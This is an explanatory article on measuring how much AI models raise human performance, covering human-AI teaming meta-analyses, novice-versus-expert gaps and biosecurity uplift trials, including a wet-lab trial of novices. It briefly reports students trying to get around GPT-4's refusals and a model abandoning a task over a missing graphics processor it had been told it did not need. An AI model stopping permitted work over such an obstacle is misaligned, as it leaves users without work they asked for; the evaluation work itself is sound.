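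The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). An experiment that used the same design for several tasks shows both patterns. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds.

| Task | People alone (U) | AI alone (M) | Pair (A) | Uplift | Gain over the better partner |
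|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People could recognize many birds, so they could overrule the AI when it was wrong. They were only slightly better than chance at judging hotel reviews, so they had little basis for overruling it. By this reasoning, a novice with a strong model is like the people judging hotel reviews. Uplift can be large because the novice starts low, but the novice's own judgment makes the pair less accurate than the model alone. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the experiment didn't test how people decided whom to trust.

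Ranking tasks by uplift alone would put the hotel reviews first, but the bird task is the only one where the pair did something neither partner could do alone. For someone who wants to use AI well, the gain over the better partner is the more useful measure. For someone worried about misuse, uplift matters even when the pair does worse than the model alone, because people can now do something they couldn't before. A large gap between A and M is also a warning, because users could improve a lot even if no one releases a better model.

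The analysis found some sign that the kind of task matters. Pairs showed a loss on tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They showed a gain on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate could be consistent with no gain. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, which are what people mostly use LLMs for.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.35). People gained more when the AI was the stronger partner, and pairs did better when each partner had a different part of the work to do.

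It's striking that such different AI systems produced the same pattern, but the second finding rests on only the 171 of 1,955 results (about 9%) that included a score for the AI alone. Studies that measure M may differ from the rest. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. An average over hundreds of experiments is also a poor guide to any one of them, and pairs did beat both partners on some tasks.

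### Skill at working with AI

Two people with the same U can have very different A scores. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated these differences using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a simplified form:

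log-odds of a right answer alone = ability alone − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer with AI = ability with AI − difficulty

Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are zero when a person has a 50% chance of being right and rise as the chance improves. Without an adjustment for difficulty, someone who used AI only on hard questions could look bad at using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly alone, while with AI Ana has an 85% chance and Ben 65%. Their ability alone is the same, but Ana's ability with AI is higher. Riedl and Weidmann found that ability alone and ability with AI are distinct, so a test of what people know can't fully predict how well they will do with a model.

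Access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but here they count as uplift because the comparison is with people working alone, not with the better of the person and the model. The similar gains suggest that most of the benefit on these problems didn't require an especially strong model.

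Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Differences in this ability showed in the conversations, according to Northeastern Global News. Some participants asked the chatbot to help them answer "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others explained that they weren't good at math and asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old.

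People with good theory of mind may have other advantages, such as patience or clear writing, so the link doesn't prove that theory of mind causes better results. But Riedl and Weidmann also found that a person's attention to what information the AI had and lacked varied from moment to moment, and that the quality of the AI's replies varied with it. Fixed differences between people can't easily explain that. In uplift trials, recording participants' experience with AI, as the 2026 guidelines recommend, may therefore not be enough. A trial that happened to recruit good communicators could produce a high A and make the model look more helpful than it would be to other people.

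### Whether the user's knowledge still matters

Does a user's subject knowledge still matter when the model knows far more? Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this, without human users, in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They gave agents based on seven models two specialist biology programs and asked them to produce results with each. To imitate users with different levels of expertise, they wrote several versions of the request. The simplest described only the task, the next added advice on how to approach it, and the most detailed added biological facts. The agents made ten attempts with each version.

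More detailed requests didn't reliably help the agents. In one of the four test cases, the added detail told the agents how long the result should be, which prevented a common mistake. In two others it made no consistent difference, and in the fourth the agents did worse as the requests became more detailed. Their most common mistake there was to take data from one source without checking a second that had the complete record. Lee and colleagues speculate that the extra detail drew the agents' attention to the first source. The study had few usable results from the strongest models in that test case, so the decline may not apply to them.

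The added facts were mostly about biology, while the agents often failed at handling data or running the software. Expertise helps only if it addresses the mistake the model is about to make, which even an expert may find hard to predict. The imitation experts in the RAND test had to guess because they gave all their advice at the start. A real expert could look at the output and point out that something was wrong.

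Some of that supervision requires no knowledge of biology. One of the models, Grok 4.3, often abandoned the task because the computer had no graphics processor, although it had been told in its instructions that it could work without one. Any attentive user could have told it to continue. Lee and colleagues think a person who asked follow-up questions and checked the work could have prevented many of the failures, even if they had never seen the software before.

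Subject knowledge has a larger role in a test of experimental decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe 20 tasks that their company, Gamow Labs, built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. This benchmark is not the LAB-Bench that Zhang and colleagues used. In each task, an agent receives the records that a laboratory had when it faced a decision and must say what to do next. Graders use 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria to compare the answer with what the laboratory decided.

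The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the 406 criteria. All five agents missed the same 182. The agents were better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

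Reilly and colleagues then picked five key decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed to evidence the agent already had, without stating the answer. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in all five cases, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

In one case, a compound had triggered a strong early signal in cells, but nobody had tested whether that signal killed them. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment but ranked it second. With the added hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6 Astra's score on that task rose from 20% to 75%. In another case, the hint corrected the key decision, but the overall score rose only from 35% to 40%.

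The first case is good evidence that the agents had the knowledge and failed to use it, because most of them had already described the right experiment. It's less clear how much a user could do about this. The people who wrote the hints knew what the laboratory had decided, so they knew what the agents needed to consider. The company ran each task only once with a hint, and it didn't report whether a second attempt without a hint, or with an unhelpful one, would also have changed the decision. The company also sells tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that agents fail in ways that more training could fix.

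The hints also differ in how much expertise they require. Anyone could learn to add a sentence to every request asking the model to separate causes from bystanders. Another hint, to judge a measurement by its whole shape and not just its peak, would probably occur only to someone familiar with the measurement. A fairer test would ask both novices and biologists to write one sentence of advice for each task, without telling them what the laboratory decided. If the biologists' advice corrected many more decisions than the novices', their knowledge would still be adding something, even though the model already had the facts.

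## Measuring whether beginners gain more than experienced users

If experienced people ask a model better questions and catch more of its errors, AI could widen the gap between them and beginners. But it could also narrow the gap, because beginners have more room to improve.

### Testing for a difference in gains

The cleanest test puts both groups in one trial, gives them the same task and randomly assigns access to the model within each group. Researchers can then calculate

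narrowing = beginners' uplift − experienced users' uplift

Suppose a model raises beginners' scores from 20% to 50% and experienced users' scores from 60% to 75%. Beginners gain 30 points and experienced users gain 15, so the gap between them narrows by 15 points, from 40 to 25. A negative narrowing would mean that the gap had widened. Statisticians call a difference in gains like this an interaction, because the model's effect depends on who is using it.

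The interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' gains, needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the interval for the beginners' gain runs from 10 to 50 points, and the interval for the experienced users' gain runs from −5 to 35. Only the beginners' gain is significant, but that doesn't show that the model helps only beginners. The interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 43, so the gap between the groups may well have widened. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes about 16 times as many.

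A limit on scores can also imitate narrowing. In this invented example, the same people take an easy test and a hard one with the same model:

| Test | Beginners | Experienced users | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% to 70% | 90% to 100% | 20 points |
| Hard | 0% to 5% | 45% to 70% | −20 points |

Experienced users could gain at most 10 points on the easy test, however much the model helped them. On the hard test, beginners got almost nothing right even with help. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would report a clear answer that the other test's results would contradict. The best way to avoid this is to include questions of widely varying difficulty and check how many people score near the top or bottom.

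Which group gains more can also depend on the measure. If beginners go from 10% to 20% and experienced users from 50% to 75%, beginners have the larger ratio (2 against 1.5), but experienced users gain more percentage points (25 against 10).

### Early trials of written plans

In the first controlled trials relevant to this question, people planned a biological attack on paper. The models tested are now long out of date, so the trials are mostly of historical interest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's RAND study of 15 teams used models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that it found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64). Fifteen teams would have been far too few to compare beginners with experienced people.

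OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that came much closer to the right design. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half had only the internet and half had both the internet and GPT-4. Each participant worked alone on five tasks in a session of up to five hours. A specialist with a PhD in virology graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the grades.

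On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail people included, rose by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI notes that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also suspects that completeness rose partly because models write at length, while people using the internet don't record everything they find.

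The measured accuracy gap widened by 0.63 points, but each of the four subgroups had only about 25 people. If scores within each subgroup had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), the confidence interval for the widening would run from about −0.9 to 2.2, which includes a substantial narrowing.

A worse problem is that the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or an error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because their model was more helpful. The experts also asked more detailed questions, which fits the widening hypothesis, but OpenAI based that observation on only ten responses from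 each group.

About half of the students used language models every day, an advantage that very few of the experts had. A trial that groups people only by their knowledge of biology may therefore mix the effect of that knowledge with the opposing effect of experience with language models. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, partly because the students were more educated than it had intended.

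### Later trials with novices

Anthropic has published more planning trials than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It evidently omitted OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published 18 months earlier.

The trial it did count appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on its tests of those models. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

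The control group averaged 25%. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged the Opus 4 result too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule out a need for stronger safeguards, and released the model with those safeguards.

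A cap on scores can make a threshold impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, and no model could have reached the upper line of 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a difference in scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues' Amazon trial was far larger, with 527 non-experts, and its results were less dramatic. Each plan received at least four grades, two from technical specialists and two from specialists in how attackers operate. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only radiological plans showed material uplift, and biology showed the least uplift of the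 four domains. Amazon then added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The quality of a model's advice is a poor guide to how much beginners gain from it. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans made with its help and 68% of the radiological plans, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. Perhaps the control group found equally good information online, or people with the model couldn't turn good instruction into a better plan.

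It's hard to say why novices gained so much in Anthropic's biology trial and so little in Amazon's. The trials used different models, tasks and scoring rules, and Anthropic's groups were small enough for a few unusually able people to shift the average. Neither trial included experienced participants, so neither can show whether beginners gain more than experienced users.

### Trials with PhD biologists

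Anthropic has run a separate series of trials in which PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Deloitte designed the scoring, which included 18 critical failures. Any one of them would probably make the protocol useless. The table combines the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and for two later models in 2026.

| Model the biologists used | Average score | Uplift ratio | Critical failures (of 18) |
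|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668, later given as 0.61 | 1.97 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | Not given | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not given | Not given | 4.3 |

The two figures for Opus 4.5 come from different system cards. Anthropic gave lower numbers for Opus 4.5 when it released Opus 4.6, and didn't explain the change. The time limit was two days for the Opus 4 groups, four for the Opus 4.5 groups, and three for the last two groups. More time also helped the control group, so Anthropic compared each model with a control group that had the same time limit.

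These small changes matter because the results fell close to the thresholds. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had registered an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important warning sign. The measured uplift was 1.97, which implies a control score of about 0.339. A control score of 0.333 would have raised the uplift above 2. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, saying that this better represented the obstacles people would meet in practice. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but not the new one. The stricter standard is defensible because a single critical failure can ruin a protocol, but the change prevents readers from comparing warnings from one model to the next.

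The two series can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and PhDs, because the two groups did different tasks. With Opus 4, which appears in both series, novices gained 2.53 times and PhDs 1.82 times. With Sonnet 3.7, novices gained 1.53 times and PhDs 1.32 times. But without the model, the novices scored 25% on their task and the PhDs about 27% on theirs, which can't mean that the two groups knew about the same amount of biology. A proper comparison would have given both groups both tasks.

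The Mythos Preview trial offers a more informative comparison, because Anthropic also had the model do the task as an agent five times, with no biologist involved. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for 12 biologists working with the model, and all five scored at or above the biologists' median. On this written task, a PhD seems to have added little to what the model could do alone. If the same holds elsewhere, a beginner who handed over the task might do about as well as an expert, and the gap would close because the user's expertise no longer mattered. But five attempts at one task are weak evidence for that, and none of the protocols was complete.

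Results were similar on tasks with more room for invention. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, and those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 here, so any extra ability the newer model had didn't improve users' scores.

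### Specialists against generalists

Anthropic's most direct evidence on narrowing comes from two 2026 exercises about protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had 16 hours and consisted of a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the others were general microbiologists.

In June, Anthropic reported that two of the three generalist teams using Claude Mythos 5 had beaten all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and suggested that the model had "nullified" the difference in specialist knowledge. In September, with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written each plan. Anthropic concluded that generalists had largely overcome their disadvantage and that specialists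 kept a modest edge. For example, the specialists had noticed a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged.

Both conclusions go further than the design allows. If the six teams in June had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. More importantly, no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been on their own or how much of that lead the model removed. The generalists also had PhDs and a partner who was good at using AI. A model that helps a microbiologist match a plant pathologist may do much less for someone who has never studied biology.

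Other findings in the same documents suggest that AI widens the gap between beginners and experienced users. In chemistry, Anthropic found that "the more expertise and model elicitation, the more capability the model provided". Users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward. When Anthropic asked its own STEM fellows to try a design task, they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

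Anthropic reports that several experts who tested Mythos Preview had independently reached the opposite conclusion, that the model "helps most where the user knows least". But one of them pointed out that people may get this impression because they can't recognize errors outside their own field. That is a serious objection to any study that asks people how much a model helped them. A beginner who accepts a wrong answer will remember it as help, while an expert will remember having to correct it. Self-reports are therefore likely to exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts, and only independent grading can correct this bias.

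Knowing the subject may also not be enough to use a model well. In July 2026, Anthropic described getting the most scientific help from models as "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers with long experience of using them. It ran no trials with people for Claude Opus 5, which it released that month, on the grounds that Mythos 5 was more capable overall. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests, urged Anthropic to expand its evaluations with people. The most useful expansion for measuring who gains more would be a single trial that tests novices, generalists and specialists, with and without the model in each group.

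### Evidence from ordinary work

Studies of ordinary jobs have larger samples and measure real results, but they also disagree about who gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed more than 5,000 customer support workers at a software company as it gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. Workers with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for beginners and the least skilled, while the most experienced and skilled workers gained little. Workers with two months of experience and the tool did about as well as those with more than six months and no tool.

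The three economists think that the tool spread the habits of the best workers, since it had learned from past conversations which replies worked. If so, the best workers gained little because the tool mostly suggested what they already did. The company didn't assign the tool entirely at random, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's, but the study compared workers who got the tool at different times, and the pattern is strong.

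A randomized trial in Kenya found the reverse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners access to a GPT-4-based business adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. But businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those that were doing badly did about 8% worse.

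Struggling and stronger owners both asked for advice, but the researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that the struggling owners asked about harder problems. This complicates the widening hypothesis, because the stronger owners may have gained more because their questions were easier for the model, rather than because they were better at judging its answers. A trial that lets people choose what to ask about can't easily separate these explanations.

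In METR's 2025 trial, which is sometimes cited as evidence that AI doesn't help experts, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI. The trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for about five years on average. It had no beginners, so it can't show that beginners would have gained more. However, the slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers already knew well. This comparison largely holds the person constant and varies what they know, and it hints that AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced users.

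The trial also gives reason to distrust impressions. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR's follow-up, despite its problem with withheld tasks, suggested that AI did save returning programmers time. Better tools probably account for much of the change, so a finding that experts gain nothing from AI can go out of date within a year.

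### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement makes sense if experience affects two separate things: how likely the model is to answer a user's question correctly, and how likely the user is to repair a wrong answer. In a simple form,

A = q + (1 − q) × c

Here A is the user's chance of success with the model, q is the chance that the model answers that user's question correctly, and c is the chance that the user spots and fixes a wrong answer. The formula assumes that users never replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table applies it to two invented tasks.

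| Task and user | Success alone | q | c | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task, beginner | 20% | 70% | 10% | 73% | 53 points |
| Routine task, experienced user | 75% | 70% | 60% | 88% | 13 points |
| Hard task, beginner | 5% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 5 points |
| Hard task, experienced user | 30% | 40% | 30% | 58% | 28 points |

The gap between the beginner and the experienced user narrows by 40 points on the routine task, because anyone can ask a good enough question and so the beginner gets most of the benefit. It widens by 23 points on the hard task, where the experienced user asks a better question and can fix some of the wrong answers.

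Customer support resembles the routine task because many customers have the same problems, and the tool already had access to the conversation, so workers didn't have to write a question. Running a business in Kenya resembles the hard task. An owner has to identify the problem, describe it to an AI adviser with no direct knowledge of the shop, and act on the answer without knowing for weeks whether it was any good. The formula can't account for the losses among struggling owners because it omits the harm done when bad advice replaces a sensible plan. That risk is greatest for people who can't tell which is better.

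How easily people can check an answer matters as much as how hard the task is. The shopkeeper in the earlier example could test her script against her till receipts even though she couldn't read the code. A check like that raises c for beginners and should narrow the gap. Most of the biology plans had no such check. A critical failure in a written protocol has no visible effect, so its author needs to know the field to notice it.

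Improving the model raises q, but not necessarily for everyone. If it mainly gets better at answering well-framed questions, experienced users will benefit first, though beginners may catch up if it also starts asking for missing details. If q reaches 100% for both groups, the gap disappears whatever the users know. Mythos Preview alone did as well as PhDs working with it, which suggests that some written tasks are approaching that point, at least in the sense that experts no longer add much.

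Agents could narrow or widen the gap between novices and experts. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that agents make specialized biological software more accessible to novices, raising the "floor", and also let experts generate and test far more designs, raising the "ceiling". Whether the gap narrows depends on which rises faster. A test with a fixed top score would tend to miss the second effect, because it can show that novices have reached the level of last year's experts but can't show how much experts have improved since then.

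Based on the formula, researchers could record how often the model's first answer was right for each group and how often people corrected a wrong one, as well as the final scores. This would show whether experienced users gained from asking better questions, checking answers better, or neither. On current evidence, the gap between beginners and experienced users seems more likely to narrow on routine tasks where the model is reliable and to widen on open-ended tasks where mistakes are hard to see, but no planning trial has tested this directly.

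Laboratory work is harder to predict. Carrying out a procedure may not be routine even when the written instructions are, and an experienced biologist may notice early signs of failure that a beginner wouldn't think to mention to a model. As of mid-2026, the existing trials had recruited novices, and nobody appeared to have published a controlled trial of experienced biologists working at the bench with and without a model.

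## Running a trial at the laboratory bench

The largest published test of whether a model helps novices with hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves several kinds of molecular biology. They designed the trial with unusual care, but far fewer participants finished the work than expected, which left the main question partly open.

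### The work and the two groups

Participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions. They started by learning to handle small amounts of liquid accurately. The next three tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. This core sequence stood in for the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic code. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. The researchers chose low-risk materials, including a virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and designed the tasks so that they didn't form one working project.

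Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Nobody showed them how the equipment worked or answered their technical questions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They weren't allowed to study the topics at home.

This put participants roughly in the position of a person working alone, except that their laboratory was already fully equipped and stocked. Hong and colleagues caution that the results can't show whether a novice could set up such a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project.

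After the four-hour course on using LLMs, 76 people could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

### Randomization, blinding and registration

An independent statistician assigned people to the groups using random numbers that a US government agency publishes. The researchers had announced in advance which numbers the statistician would use, so outsiders could check that nobody had redrawn the numbers to get a more convenient split. The two groups were similar in age, field of study and experience with biology. The most noticeable difference was that 12 people in the model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control group. This difference probably helped the model group, if it had any effect.

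Thirteen people in the model group and 12 in the control group did not meet the attendance rules, so dropouts probably did little to distort the comparison. The main analysis counted anyone who left as not having completed the tasks.

Couriers mixed the two groups' samples together so that the scorers wouldn't know which group a sample came from. They also held samples back until they had a batch, because a scorer might have guessed a sample's group from its arrival time. Instruments took most of the measurements, so the scorers had little room to be generous anyway.

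Before the participants began, the researchers registered their main outcome on a public website: the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They registered a fuller analysis plan after the trial had started, but before they learned who was in which group. Registration lets readers see when researchers change their plans, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

Hong and colleagues made at least three changes. On the second day, when few people could meet the standard for handling liquids, they added an easier one that let people move on. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little starting material for anyone to produce more. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one that works better with small numbers. These changes look reasonable, and the researchers made them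 without knowing the group assignments, so they couldn't have chosen them to favor either group.

One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. AI companies benefit from a finding of low uplift, but blinded scoring and a registered main outcome make it hard for any funder to influence the result. Hong and colleagues also say that funders had no authority over the design.

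### What happened

Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The table shows the results for everyone the statistician assigned, including those who dropped out.

| Task | With models | Without models | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
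| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and the clearest sign of help was in growing cells. Half of the model group had succeeded at this by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. People with models also typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control group.

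The virus result probably overstates how much the models helped with that task. Participants could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells successfully, which 53 people with models and 42 without did. Of those, 14 with models (26%) and nine without (21%) went on to produce the virus. Part of the model group's lead in this task therefore came from its lead in growing cells. Even comparing 26% with 21% isn't quite fair, since the people who qualified in one group may have differed from those who qualified in the other.

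### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The p-value for the core sequence was 0.759. If the models had made no difference, chance would have given the model group at least four of the nine completions about 76% of the time. The result is therefore what one would expect from a useless model. But the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could also have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been without them, or multiplied it by about 2.6.

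Only a large difference between the groups would have been statistically significant. With five completions in the control group, the model group would have needed at least 13 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Thirteen of 77 is nearly 17%, about 2.6 times the control group's rate. Even if the model had truly doubled novices' chances, its group would usually have had fewer than 13 completions. Active Site also points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completions would have put the model group ahead.

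The completions also came from a few people who were good at several tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, one or two people in the control group and about two in the model group would have completed the sequence. Instead, five in the control group and four in the model group did. The main result therefore depended heavily on which group a handful of able participants were assigned to. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but in any single trial it can easily give one group two or three more of these participants than the other.

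The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence, a gap of 21.6 percentage points. The confidence interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with a gap close to the one they assumed. The interval for the ratio is much less informative, because it still includes 2.15, the ratio of the two assumed rates.

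Both statements are correct, because doubling a small number adds little. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many more people could do the work. If 1,000 people like these participants tried the same tasks under the same conditions, a gain of 6.9 points would mean 69 more completions. That is a plausible upper limit for the models and novices in the trial, but it doesn't apply to later models, people with months of practice using them, or experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

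### How the trial came to be too small

To decide how many people to recruit, researchers have to guess the success rates in advance. A common approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the expected success rate without the model and p₂ the expected rate with it. The 1.645 is for a test at the 0.05 level that looks only for an improvement, and the 1.282 is for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. With rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives about 72 people per group. Hong and colleagues used a slightly more exact version and got 75. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, a trial needs roughly four times as many people if the true gap is half as large.

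The planners built their overall rates from a guess for each task:

| Task | Expected, without → with models | Observed, without → with models |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% |
| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% |

They were nearly right about how many people would grow cells without a model, although Hong and colleagues write that this rate was much higher than anticipated. They were badly wrong about the other two tasks. They also expected models to help most with assembling DNA, where they made no visible difference, and least with growing cells, where there was the clearest sign that they helped. Other people made similar mistakes about the totals. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill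 Uplift*, and the median was 12% without models and 27% with them.

Because the control rate turned out to be 6.6%, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). According to the formula, a trial would need about 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the smaller effect, nearly six times as many as took part.

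Statisticians often distrust power calculations made after a trial, because putting the observed effect into the formula only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only the control group's rate from the data and calculating how well the trial could have detected effects of sizes they specified separately.

### What a pilot and a different outcome could have done

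The planners ran some pilot tests and consulted experts, but the results were too optimistic. A larger pilot with real novices would probably have exposed the problem, even if it had covered only part of the sequence. Suppose ten novices had tried only to assemble DNA, with the internet and as much time as the trial later allowed. At the expected success rate of 58.5%, about six should have succeeded. The chance of three or fewer succeeding was only 7% at that rate, but about 91% at the rate the control group later achieved. Such a pilot would have occupied a laboratory for several weeks, but it could have shown the planners that they needed to recruit more people, allow more time or make the task easier.

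They could also have chosen a main outcome that about half the participants were likely to reach. If the control rate is 55%, as it was for growing cells, a trial of the same size would detect a doubling of the odds about two times in three. The drawback is that growing cells is not itself the concern. Active Site chose the full sequence because building the virus requires succeeding at all three tasks. A compromise would be to register a score for how far each person gets as the main outcome, and completion of the sequence as a second outcome.

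Hong and colleagues had registered a similar measure, a milestone partway through each task. The milestones came fairly late, so the researchers couldn't use them to distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had hardly begun. The milestone for producing a virus was also harder than the task itself. Among people with models, 14 succeeded at the task but only ten reached the milestone. One likely reason is that the researchers lowered the standard for success after the trial but left the milestone unchanged. Milestones need to be piloted as much as the final outcome does.

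### Analyses added afterward

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. The model group led at 21 of 22 steps, all but the last step in assembling DNA. Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its own summary, with the same exception. The steps depend on one another, so this lead is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, in which case a lead that wide would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials.

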